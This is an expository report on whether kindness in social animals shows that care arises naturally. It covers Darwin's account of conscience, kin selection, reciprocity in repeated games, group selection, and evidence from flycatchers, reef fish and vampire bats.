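# Kindness in Social Animals as Evidence of How Natural Kindness Is

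## What is being asked, and what counts as kindness?

Many animals help one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists vampire bats that regurgitate blood for group members who failed to feed that night, birds that bring food to another pair's chicks, and sterile ant workers that spend their lives tending the queen and her larvae. Biologists call behaviour prosocial if it benefits another individual, whatever the motive and however much the helper gives up. Kindness, or care, is narrower. It means being moved by another's need or welfare for its own sake, not only for something in return. The facts about helping bear on the old question of how natural kindness is. Kindness might arise almost anywhere that creatures with aims of their own have to live together, or it might need particular conditions, such as relatives close by and young that cannot feed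 themselves, which evolved in only some lineages.

### Darwin's conscience and Darwin's bees

One chapter of Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) has material for both answers. Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as a human's.

The fuller text of Darwin's second edition (1874) gives the reasoning in steps. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and do them services. These instincts are always present, whereas hunger and the wish for revenge pass. An animal that can remember its actions will therefore keep comparing the faded impulse it satisfied with the lasting social instinct it overrode, and the comparison is painful. Darwin's example is a swallow that deserts its nestlings when the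 urge to migrate prevails. If the bird could reflect as humans do, it would reach the south unable to stop picturing its young dying of cold and hunger. Language then lets the community tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to those expectations.

Darwin went on to write that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely "aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin doubted it, citing human practices such as female infanticide. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees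 moral. He answered that the bee's instincts had evolved for the good of its community.

Sidgwick's objection is the more interesting of the two because it rests on an assumption Darwin did not make, that intelligence softens an animal's instincts, whatever they are. Darwin predicted that an intelligent social animal would have a conscience, but he thought its way of life would determine what it felt it ought to do, so a bee could have a conscience without being merciful. To show that kindness is inevitable, Darwin's proposition needs a further premise about what the social instincts contain and where they come from.

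Darwin thought that pleasure in company was probably an extension of the affections between parents and offspring, and that the social instincts seem to develop where the young stay with their parents for a long time. In the 1874 edition he added those affections to the proposition itself, which had not mentioned them in 1871. Hale, a historian of science, also reads Darwin as tracing genuine concern for others to maternal, parental and filial instincts, together with natural selection between groups. Darwin observed that people also act kindly in the hope of receiving good in return, but he treated this as strengthening human sympathy, not as its root.

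Darwin also thought animal sympathy had limits. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* that an ape able to judge its own case might insist that apes would help members of their own troop, risk their lives for them and take charge of their orphans. But it would have to admit that "disinterested love for all living creatures" was beyond its comprehension.

### What the two views predict

The repeated-interaction view holds that kindness tends to arise wherever agents with their own aims deal with one another repeatedly, because partners who will meet again do better by treating each other well. Real regard for a partner might be a reliable way to do so. If this is right, care should increase with the length and frequency of interaction, and kinship and parenthood should matter only because they keep the same individuals together. Given enough interaction, care should also develop between unrelated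 partners, between members of different species, and in minds that did not evolve.

According to the evolutionary-conditions view, kindness evolves only under certain conditions, such as relatedness and dependent young. Care should then be concentrated in the lineages that meet those conditions and weaken with distance from the family or the group. Animals in other lineages could trade benefits for millions of years without coming to care what happens to one another. The primatologist Frans de Waal gave an account of this kind in National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, suggesting that the brain circuits behind empathy in rats, elephants, dolphins and apes began with the care that mammal mothers gave their young. In the experiment the article describes, every female rat freed a trapped companion, compared with three-quarters of the males. That fits his account, though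 a sex difference in one experiment could have many other causes.

Studying most of the animals that people think of as kind can't show which view is right. A monkey troop includes relatives, helpless infants, and long acquaintances who deal with each other repeatedly, so both views predict some care there. The informative cases are those where only some of these conditions are present, either because unrelated animals deal with each other constantly or because parents care devotedly for their young but adults otherwise live alone.

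Both views could be partly right. Care could start in the family and spread to unrelated companions through repeated dealings, which is close to what Darwin believed. Repeated dealings would then widen kindness but could not create it. This matters a good deal for any mind that has such dealings but no history of family care.

### Three distinctions

"Altruism" has two meanings, and arguments about animals go wrong when they confuse them. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive. The extreme case is the sterile worker ant, which leaves no offspring but greatly helps the queen's, presumably without thinking about it. Formal models of helping address why selection ever favours such behaviour. Psychological altruism depends on motive. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) sets out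 the standard account, which requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being, one that the agent does not hold merely as a means to something else the agent wants.

Biological and psychological altruism do not imply each other. A mother that wants her offspring to do well for its own sake is a psychological altruist, but she is usually not a biological one, because helping her offspring raises her own reproductive success. The evolutionary-conditions view therefore does not make kindness fake by tracing it to parental care. Ants can be biological altruists without being psychological ones, so a colony full of self-sacrificing ants is not evidence of kindness.

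A second distinction is between why selection favoured a behaviour (its ultimate explanation) and what in the animal produces it now (its proximate explanation). In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) illustrate it with Niko Tinbergen's study of black-headed gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. The proximate explanation is that a gull tends to remove objects that are white or egg-coloured, frilly at the edge and as light as a feather. The ultimate explanation is that removing the shells makes the brood harder for aerial predators such as herring gulls to find. Both explanations can be true, and the proximate one does not require the gull to be thinking about predators.

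Helping works the same way. Selection may favour it because helpers gain in the long run, while the helper itself has no thought of gain. Cheney (2011), in *Extent and limits of cooperation in animals*, reports a proposal by Schino and Aureli that animals keep a kind of emotional bookkeeping. Each friendly exchange strengthens a bond with that partner, and the bond prompts later help without any tally of favours. She adds that people, too, are unlikely to form close friendships because they expect to live longer, even if friendship has that effect. A payoff in evolutionary time therefore leaves the animal's motive open. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. An "ultimate desire" in the philosophers' sense belongs to the animal's present psychology, so for a biologist it is part of a proximate explanation.)

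The last distinction is between convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve a similar trait independently, and common descent, in which they inherit it from a shared ancestor. Darwin noted parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it", in spiders and starfishes, and in earwigs alone within a larger group. Spiders and birds that tend their young are a plausible case of convergence. Darwin thought it probable that humans descend from ape-like ancestors that were already social, in which case humans and apes may have inherited some of their sympathy from them. The distinction affects how strong the evidence is, because if de Waal is right about mammal mothers, empathy in rats, elephants, dolphins and apes should be counted as one case of empathy evolving rather than four.

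### Four grades of helping

Much of the disagreement about animal kindness comes from using one word for very different kinds of behaviour. We can sort these into four grades according to what the help depends on.

1. Cooperation that pays at once. Darwin described hamadryas baboons that gather round a stone too large for one animal, turn it over together and share the insects underneath.
2. Help conditional on a return. In an experiment that Cheney describes, pied flycatchers could help one of two neighbours to mob an owl. They favoured the neighbour that had recently helped them over one that the experimenters had kept from helping.
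3. Response to another's need. Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, found that rats learned to open a restrainer holding a cagemate and left empty ones shut. They did so even when the two could not make contact afterwards.
4. Care for those who cannot repay, or who are outsiders. Darwin's informant Blyth saw Indian crows feeding two or three blind companions.

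The grades rank the evidence by how much it would show, but not every lineage passes through them in order. Darwin supposed that a tiger, which is not social, sympathises with its own young and no other animal, so a response to need can exist without cooperation between adults.

Evidence for a lower grade doesn't support a higher one, because an observation favours a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Baboons that get insects by turning stones together will do so whether or not they care about each other, so watching them do it is almost no evidence of care. Microbes are an even clearer case. West and colleagues imagine two species of bacteria, each feeding on the other's waste, in which one species evolves to make more waste because the other then returns more. This is cooperation in the full biological sense, among organisms without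 a nervous system.

Conditional help comes a little closer to kindness, since the actor gives something up first. But West and colleagues insist that reciprocity is not altruism, because the helper gains over its lifetime. As for the psychology, Cheney thinks simple association could explain the flycatchers' behaviour, with each bird learning to avoid a neighbour it linked with a bad experience. An animal that returned favours out of attachment would look the same to an observer as one that did so by rote.

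An animal can respond to another's need without caring about the other animal. A trapped rat gives off signs of distress, and the rat outside may open the door only because it dislikes them. *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'*, a 2012 Oxford University release, argues that helping for this reason would be psychologically selfish. Some helping may also be neither selfish nor caring. Doris and colleagues discuss a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett that some helping comes from habit, or from responses that selection has built in, with no ultimate desire behind it.

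Experiments can distinguish these grades by checking whether help continues after researchers remove the immediate gain, then the prospect of a return, and then the distress but not the need. Few studies do all of this, and the standard is hard to meet even with humans. Toddlers of 18 months will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an experimenter has dropped. Doris and colleagues still call such findings at best a step towards showing altruistic desires, since earlier rewards or a wish for approval could explain them. It would be unreasonable to demand proof in rats that nobody has obtained in children, so it is more sensible to ask which explanation each result makes more likely.

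The top grade needs the same caution. Darwin also cited an old, completely blind pelican found very fat on a salt lake in Utah, and concluded that its companions must have fed it for a long time. Its fatness suggests this, but in his account nobody saw the feeding. He argued that such cases are much too rare for a special instinct to have developed, so the cause would be some more general sympathy. Their rarity also makes them hard to check. The grade also combines two separate demands, kindness to those who cannot repay it and kindness to those outside the group. A blind companion fits only the first description, and a healthy stranger only the second. Darwin's ape, which adopts orphans but is indifferent to most living creatures, meets only the first demand.

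## Why does natural selection ever favour helping?

An animal that gives up food or safety for another should, other things being equal, leave fewer offspring than a neighbour that takes help and gives none. Over the generations helpers should dwindle to nothing, even though a population of helpers would do better on average than a population without any. Biologists know several ways out of this. To make them comparable, suppose that an act of help between two animals costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3, both counted in expected offspring. (These are large amounts for a beakful of food, but only the ratio matters.)

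### Relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the reproductive success the helper loses, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and r is their genetic relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

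A gene that makes its bearer help a full sibling can spread because the sibling has an even chance of carrying it too. If the bearer loses 1 offspring and the sibling gains 3, the gain through the sibling is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 lost, so the gene spreads. A cousin has only a 1/8 chance of carrying the gene, so the same help brings a gain of 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and a gene for helping cousins on these terms dies out. For the gene to spread, a sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a cousin more than eight times. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the gains equal the loss.

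Selection can favour helping relatives without animals having to work out who their relatives are. Bshary and Bergmüller (2008) explain in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping* that when animals settle near their birthplace, their neighbours are more closely related to them than average, so selection can favour helping neighbours indiscriminately. Where helpers do discriminate, a familiar smell or having grown up together may be enough to identify kin.

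The benefit to the recipient, b, and the cost to the helper matter as much as relatedness. A chick that can't feed itself may survive only because an adult gives it food the adult could easily spare, while a grown sibling that forages for itself gains much less from the same food. Helpless young therefore raise b, so selection can favour helping where it otherwise would not. This is why the evolutionary-conditions view includes dependent young alongside relatedness.

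Biologists disagree about how widely the rule applies. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, doubts that one benefit and one cost can describe real cooperation, where several individuals may contribute and their contributions may not simply add up. The usual remedy is to fit a straight line to one generation's data and treat the slopes as b and c. The inequality then always matches the direction in which the trait changed, but researchers knew that direction before fitting the line. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a family of rules with extra terms for effects that curve or interact. Hamilton's original rule covers linear, independent effects, and everyone agrees that it works for those. The sibling and cousin sums above assume such effects.

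### Returned favours

Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour help between unrelated animals if the recipient later returns it. Theorists usually study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs in Maskin (2009), *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, are the same as if each player who cooperated gave up 1 and the other player gained 3. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

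| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they both score 0, when they would each have scored 2 by cooperating.

Natural selection can favour helping when two individuals may meet again. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) recounts how this strategy won Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which game theorists' programs played each other over 200 rounds. Let w be the probability of another round, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each gains b from being helped and loses c by helping, so each earns b − c per round. A player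 who always defects earns b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat therefore earns more than always defecting if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the chance of meeting again must exceed 1/3 for tit-for-tat to earn more than defection against a tit-for-tat partner. If the chance is 0.8, partners meet for five rounds on average, and tit-for-tat earns 10 while defection earns 3. If it is 0.2, they meet for only 1.25 rounds on average, and tit-for-tat earns 2.5, less than the defector's 3. This calculation doesn't establish whether real animals meet the conditions for reciprocity.

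The inequality also assumes that tit-for-tat is already common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each of them and gets nothing back. With five expected rounds, the strategy does better than defection only once it makes up more than an eighth of the population. Tit-for-tat players can start from lower numbers if they mostly meet each other, as relatives living together would, so family life may be what lets reciprocity begin. Longer relationships also lower the threshold, to about half a per cent with a hundred expected rounds.

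### What repetition alone delivers

The best-known argument for the repeated-interaction view relies on tit-for-tat, but that is one of many strategies that can persist in a repeated game. According to the folk theorem of game theory, if the players give enough weight to the future, any feasible pair of average payoffs that leaves both better off than mutual defection can arise in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Because the theory allows so many outcomes, Maskin calls it "practically unfalsifiable."

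Evolution can weed out the wasteful equilibria if players occasionally make mistakes. Maskin considers players who all cooperate in one round and defect in the next, and who defect for ever if anyone breaks the pattern. They average 1 per round, half of what steady cooperation would give them. Without mistakes, no mutant can invade, because one that keeps to the pattern does no better than the rest and one that breaks it gets 0 from then on. But once a mistake has broken the pattern, a mutant can cooperate for one round as a signal, continue if its partner does the same, and otherwise defect like everyone else. It loses almost nothing against the old type and does much better against other mutants like itself.

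Maskin and Drew Fudenberg used this idea to prove that if mistakes are rare but possible, and players are patient, any evolutionarily stable strategy in this Prisoner's Dilemma must be almost fully cooperative. (A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can do better in a population that uses it.) This is strong theoretical support for the repeated-interaction view, but the result depends on the game. Maskin describes another game in which a stable strategy earns the players 2 each, although other outcomes would earn them a total of 5. Deviation is punished with one of those better outcomes, split 4 to 1, so a mutant has no improvement to offer.

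If players never make mistakes, no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is permanently secure. Even when no mutant can do better than the established strategy, one that does equally well can spread by chance and let in a third type that could not have invaded alone. García and van Veelen show how this happens to tit-for-tat. While everyone is cooperating, unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as tit-for-tat players, so they can become more common by chance. Over five rounds, a defector scores 15 against an unconditional cooperator and 3 against a tit-for-tat player, while cooperators score 10 against each other. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 7/12 of the population, a defector does better than anyone else. Cooperation then collapses, and reciprocators have to rebuild it.

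Under some conditions these collapses become rare. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated players who copy successful strategies and sometimes try random new ones. Populations of 1,000 players who remembered two rounds and had a 1 per cent chance of trying a random strategy reached the highest possible payoff in almost every game, including Prisoner's Dilemmas. Nowak argues that cooperation usually fails when reciprocators drift into leniency, and that a large, varied population slows this drift. When the chance of trying a random strategy was below 0.01 per cent, even a population of 1,000 spent more time defecting than cooperating. The rates that worked look high for genetic mutation, though perhaps not for animals that learn by trying things out. The populations evolved whatever paid most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma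 that is often steady cooperation, but in games where taking turns at defecting pays more, they evolved turn-taking.

Repetition can also reward domination. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two scores, whatever the other does. They used the conventional payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. In one of these strategies, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. Its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then always three times its partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 and the extortioner about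 3.73. Refusing would hurt both, so it makes sense only if the partner thinks the extortioner might relent.

Extortion fares poorly in large evolving populations because successful extortioners increasingly meet each other and then get only the payoff for mutual defection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, extortion helped to break up defection and then gave way to more cooperative strategies. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studied "generous" strategies, in which a player loses more than its partner whenever the two depart from mutual cooperation. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies could replace extortioners and resist being replaced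 by them. Simulated populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

This rescue depends on extortioners meeting each other. When Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them as two separate populations, extortioners no longer did. If the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them, and in one case took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. A long relationship between different species may therefore settle into one-sided exploitation, which is a problem for the view that enough interaction produces care between species as well as within them.

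### Help that needs no repayment

Much helping may benefit the helper even if nobody returns the favour. In pseudo-reciprocity, the helper invests in a recipient whose own self-interested behaviour then benefits the helper. For example, many insects and plants feed ants, which drive off predators to guard their food source. Suppose providing the food reduces the helper's fitness by 1 unit, and protection adds 3 units when a predator comes. If a predator comes half the time, the expected gain from protection is 1.5 units, so feeding the ants is worthwhile. If one comes only a fifth of the time, the expected gain is 0.6 units, so feeding them is a net loss. Bshary and Bergmüller note that real partnerships vary in this way from year to year. The ants have no temptation to cheat, because guarding their food is already their best option.

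Partner choice discourages cheating only when cheats can't quickly replace the partners they lose. Suppose a cheated partner leaves, and the cheat then spends a round with nobody to play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cheat gets 3 + 0 over two rounds, while an honest player gets 2 + 2. But a cheat that finds a new victim at once gets 6 and does better than the honest player. Bshary and Bergmüller therefore require that potential cheats outnumber the partners who choose among them. Bystanders can also discourage cheating by choosing partners they have seen treat others well.

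Selection can also favour helping when the helper depends on the recipient doing well, which is called interdependence. Gilbert Roberts proposed in 2005 that the r in Hamilton's rule could stand for any stake that one individual has in another's fitness, whether it comes from shared genes or from depending on the other to survive or breed. Suppose two unrelated animals defend a territory together, and each unit of fitness one gains is worth 0.4 to the other. If helping gives the partner 3 units and takes 1 from the helper, the helper gets back 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so selection favours helping even if the partner never does anything in return. If a replacement partner is easy to find, the stake might fall to 0.2 and the return to 0.6, and selection would no longer favour helping. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis and colleagues, 2018) applies the same reasoning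 to mates, people who pool risks and comrades in battle.

Interdependence complicates the choice between the two views of kindness. It doesn't require kinship, so a version of the evolutionary-conditions view limited to families would be wrong. But repeated dealings don't necessarily create interdependence, since two traders may meet every day for years without either caring whether the other is replaced.

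### Selection between groups

Helping might also spread because groups with more helpers outdo groups with fewer. Take two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Without any altruism, each member would have 2 offspring. Each altruist has 1 fewer, but its help gives every member of its group, itself included, 0.5 more.

| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists | Average over both |
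|---|---|---|---|
| **Offspring per altruist** | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| **Offspring per non-altruist** | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |

Altruists have fewer offspring than their companions in both groups, but their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 55 per cent because most of them live in the more productive group. If each group had five altruists, the altruists would have 3.5 offspring each against 4.5 for the others, and their share would fall. The rise can last only if groups keep forming unevenly, because the altruists' share falls within each group.

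Many biologists once assumed that selection between groups would easily outweigh selection within them. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, describe how most biologists dismissed group selection after that assumption was rebutted, and how researchers later revived the idea with models in which selection within groups often undermines selection between them. Some recent models link altruism within groups to war between them.

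The remaining dispute is whether this is a separate route. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, holds that kin selection and selection between groups are two perspectives on one process. The example above illustrates this. An altruist's companions are altruists 64 per cent of the time, and a non-altruist's 36 per cent. The difference, 0.29, corresponds to r. Each altruist gives the other nine 4.5 in total, at a net loss to itself of 0.5. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.29 gives 1.3, which exceeds that loss by 0.8, exactly the altruists' lead in the last column. Bshary and Bergmüller would drop the term "group selection" and speak of competition between groups, since helping still has to raise the helper's inclusive fitness (its own reproduction plus its effect on relatives', weighted by relatedness).

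Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, replies that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. The two methods agree in the example, but each altruist there adds the same fixed amount, which is the case Hamilton's rule handles best. The argument continues in Martins and Nomura (2026), *Beyond formal equivalence*. It has limited bearing on kindness, because on either account altruists must help other altruists more often than they would by chance, and neither account gives any reason to expect goodwill towards everyone.

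### Behaviour and motive

All these models describe what individuals do and what they gain by it. A strategy in the repeated games is a list of probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. It specifies no motive, and a computer program could follow it as well as an animal could. Even "generous" in Stewart and Plotkin's results refers only to how the two players' scores are related.

Something in the animal still has to produce the helping, and caring about others might do so. Bshary and Bergmüller point out that animals learn largely from immediate rewards and value delayed rewards much less, so they would have trouble learning to help for a distant return. They suggest that in humans, emotions make helping immediately rewarding. An animal that cared what happened to its partner would likewise help now, without foreseeing any later benefit.

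Caring would suit some routes to helping better than others. Reciprocity requires an animal to stop helping a cheat, and one that kept caring for the cheat and helping it would let defectors in, as unconditional cooperators do. Affection that cools after a betrayal would avoid this. A parent feeding a helpless chick has no returned favours to track, and an animal that depends on its companion's survival has little reason to track them, so responding to need would serve both well. This modestly supports the evolutionary-conditions view. The support is only modest because an inherited habit of feeding whatever begs in the nest would save the same chicks with the same effort, and nothing in the models favours a parent that cares over one that merely has the habit.

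## How often do animals return favours?

More than fifty years after Robert Trivers's 1971 argument about returned favours, biologists still disagree about how common reciprocity, or help that depends on the help received from the partner, is in animals. Some think it hardly exists outside humans, while others think it may be everywhere. The repeated-interaction view of kindness would be hard to defend if animals that meet for years rarely helped each other in return. But finding reciprocity would not be enough to establish the view, which also requires partners to come to care about each other. An animal could keep up a fair exchange all its life just by following a rule such as "help whoever helped last time".

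### Why it might be rare

In *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), Hammerstein complained that three decades of research had found only a modest number of examples in animals. He blamed the theory, because the two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have to stay together, as if by "magic glue", whereas a real animal can take a benefit, leave and look for a new partner.

Hammerstein's example is the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs are scarce, so a fish would gain by fertilising one partner's eggs and moving on to the next. Hamlets take turns providing eggs in small parcels, so a cheat can fertilise only one parcel without giving eggs in return. Hammerstein compares them to drug dealers who trade a large amount of heroin a portion at a time. If two hamlets had to stay together, neither would have a reason to cheat, since both need their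 eggs fertilised before nightfall. Their turn-taking, which resembles tit-for-tat, therefore makes sense only because either fish could leave.

Hammerstein also noticed that the convincing cases were nearly all quick exchanges. Impala have teeth adapted to combing out ticks but can't reach their own heads and necks, so two animals take turns grooming each other, and each gives about as much as it gets. Standard models predict reciprocity whether the return takes a second or a year, but an animal that learns by association should manage only quick exchanges, because it mainly links events that happen close together in time.

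A year later, Stevens and Hauser argued in *Why be nice?* that animals rarely return favours because most are too impatient, count too roughly and forget too much. Impatience is the easiest of these to measure. In the formula they use, a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. Estimates of k for food are 0.67 per second in pigeons and 0.17 per second in rats, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 13 per cent of its value for a pigeon and 37 per cent for a rat. For people and money, k is about 0.014 per month, so a reward a year away keeps 86 per cent. Suppose an animal gives up 1 unit of food to help a partner that is certain to give back 3. On these figures, a pigeon should help only if the food comes back within 3 seconds, and a rat only if it comes back within 12.

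Blue jays playing a Prisoner's Dilemma for food kept cooperating only if their food accumulated in view over several rounds before they could eat it, and only against a partner that played tit-for-tat. Rats in *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism* (2019) learned to cooperate in the same game, but cooperated less once the experimenters raised the immediate reward for defecting. Cotton-top tamarins could pull a tool that fed an unrelated neighbour but not themselves. They pulled more often for a neighbour that always pulled for them than for one that never did, but overall they pulled less than half the time, and less as each game went on. Stevens and Hauser concluded that reciprocity between unrelated animals is rare if not absent, and that most animal cooperation benefits either the cooperator immediately or its relatives.

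Their own article contains a reason for doubt. Blue jays are impatient in the laboratory, but they spend the autumn hiding acorns to eat later. If a jay can be patient about acorns but not about pellets, its behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be a poor guide to how it treats its neighbours.

### A question of definition

*The Reciprocity Controversy* (Carter, 2014) argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers kept narrowing its definition. Trivers had defined it broadly, but once tit-for-tat became the model, some researchers counted only animals that kept score and planned ahead. Others looked only for quick alternation between two partners, ignoring long-standing relationships and the freedom to choose other partners. Critics also wanted proof that helping lowered the helper's fitness at the time, though reciprocity works by preventing such losses. They could dismiss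 almost any case as pseudo-reciprocity, because they could usually think of a self-interested reason for returning the favour.

Score-keeping is the least reasonable of these requirements, because most human favours would not meet it. Carter points out that people feel more obliged to repay strangers than friends, and that explicitly keeping count between friends can cause offence. Someone who insists on repaying a favour immediately seems not to expect to meet the other person again.

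The pied flycatcher is Carter's best example of evidence answering objections. In 30 of 32 trials of the owl-mobbing experiment, the birds chose to help the neighbour that had helped them. Critics replied that mobbing might demand too little of the helper to count as help. The experimenters then varied the distance between nest boxes. At 20 to 24 metres, where an owl at a neighbour's nest endangers both nests, the birds always joined in, whatever the neighbour had done before. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped them.

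A further experiment tested whether flycatchers treat neighbours that won't help differently from those that can't. The researchers removed a pair while its neighbours were mobbing an owl. When they played the missing pair's alarm calls, so that the pair seemed to be at home and unwilling to come, the neighbours later helped it in only 2 of 20 cases. When they played no calls, the neighbours helped in 20 of 21. Hammerstein had thought that telling an unwilling partner from an unable one took impressive mental abilities. The flycatchers managed it in this case, though perhaps only by associating a neighbour's calls with its failure to come.

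In *Correlated pay-offs are key to cooperation*, Taborsky, Frommen and Riehl (2016) went further than Carter, arguing that a rule as simple as "help anyone if helped by someone" can keep cooperation stable under a wide range of conditions, and may be ubiquitous. Even a rule about a particular partner can be easy to follow. In pairs of rabbitfish on coral reefs, the two fish take turns, one keeping watch while the other feeds. *Coordinated vigilance provides evidence for direct reciprocity in coral reef fishes* (2015) explains that this requires little memory because each fish has one partner, keeps it for a long time, and gets its turn straight away.

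Definitions do not explain every failure to find reciprocity. Carter mentions two experiments in which captive chimpanzees showed no clear tendency to help the partners that had helped them. He suggests that old friendships may have hidden the effect, since one chimpanzee always pulled for the same partner. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any negative result in animals that know each other, so reciprocity needs to be tested between strangers.

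Carter is probably right that reciprocity is common under the broad definition. But he also counts plants that cut off supplies to root bacteria that give nothing back, and nobody would call the plants kind. The broader the definition, the less we can learn about care from an example of reciprocity, so this report considers how an animal returns favours as well as whether it does.

### Four ways of returning a favour

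Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, distinguish four mechanisms that could lead an animal to return help.

| Mechanism | What decides whether the animal helps | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-wired** | Receiving help triggers giving at once | Plants and the fungi on their roots |
| **Attitudinal** | How the last encounter went | Norway rats |
| **Emotion-based** | A bond built up over many encounters | Vampire bats |
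| **Calculated** | An account of who gave what, when and how much | Adult humans, mainly with strangers and in business |

The argument about memory and counting applies mainly to calculated reciprocity, which people aren't good at either. In one experiment, volunteers who tried to keep track of ten partners over several rounds made mistakes more than a fifth of the time. The emotional bookkeeping that Schino and Aureli proposed avoids this problem. Bonds may also last, since ravens can tell former companions from other ravens after three years apart.

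Trivers proposed an emotional mechanism for humans from the start. He suggested that sympathy moves people to help, gratitude reflects how helpful someone has been, guilt keeps people from cheating, and trust guides their choice of partners. If Trivers is right, selection for exchange can produce real concern for a partner, as the repeated-interaction view requires, because concern motivates the exchange. Gratitude or trust would also have to direct sympathy towards partners who return help.

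An animal can return favours without having any of these emotions. Its good attitude towards a partner may be just a learned association between that partner and food. A bond, which involves a lasting preference for a particular individual, is closer to kindness, but an animal can be attached to a companion for comfort without caring how the companion fares.

### Vampire bats

A vampire bat can starve within two or three days of its last meal, and a hungry bat may beg a roost-mate to regurgitate blood. Gerald Wilkinson's 1984 study made this sharing the textbook case of reciprocity. According to Hammerstein, Wilkinson showed that a hungry female was more likely to get blood from an unrelated female she had fed before.

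Hammerstein was not convinced that this was reciprocity, because Wilkinson had not tested whether a bat that refused to give would get less in future. The bats might like some companions more than others, perhaps for their smell, and feed the ones they like. Roost-mates in the wild are often relatives, so kin selection could favour such preferences, and among unrelated captives the result would look like reciprocity. This is a good objection to calling the behaviour reciprocity but a much weaker one to calling it kind, since a bat that feeds companions because it likes them is closer to caring than one that only returns favours.

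Later experiments with captive bats found the same pattern. Researchers removed a bat from its colony, withheld food for a day, returned it and recorded which bats fed it. The donors were mostly bats it had fed before. Schweinfurth and Call report that past help explained donations better than relatedness did. Bats with more unrelated associates received more food when researchers temporarily removed their main partner.

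None of this evidence meets Hammerstein's objection, because old companions may have liked each other from the beginning. Carter, Farine and colleagues therefore began with strangers in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020). They caught 19 females at one site in Panama and 8 at another, introduced them in pairs or groups of four, and then put them all in one large cage. Over 15 months they ran 638 trials in which they returned a fasted bat to its cage and watched which bats groomed it and which fed it.

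Giving blood is a bigger sacrifice than grooming, and fewer pairs of bats began doing it. New grooming relationships formed in 52 per cent of the possible pairs, and new food-sharing relationships in only 11 per cent. Before a first donation, the hungry bat groomed its future donor more and more often, and the rate levelled off afterwards. In pairs where sharing didn't develop, grooming of the potential donor stayed low. Thirteen pairs of former strangers came to feed each other, against the 4.6 expected by chance. Carter and colleagues conclude that the bats were raising the stakes, testing a partner with small favours before risking a large one.

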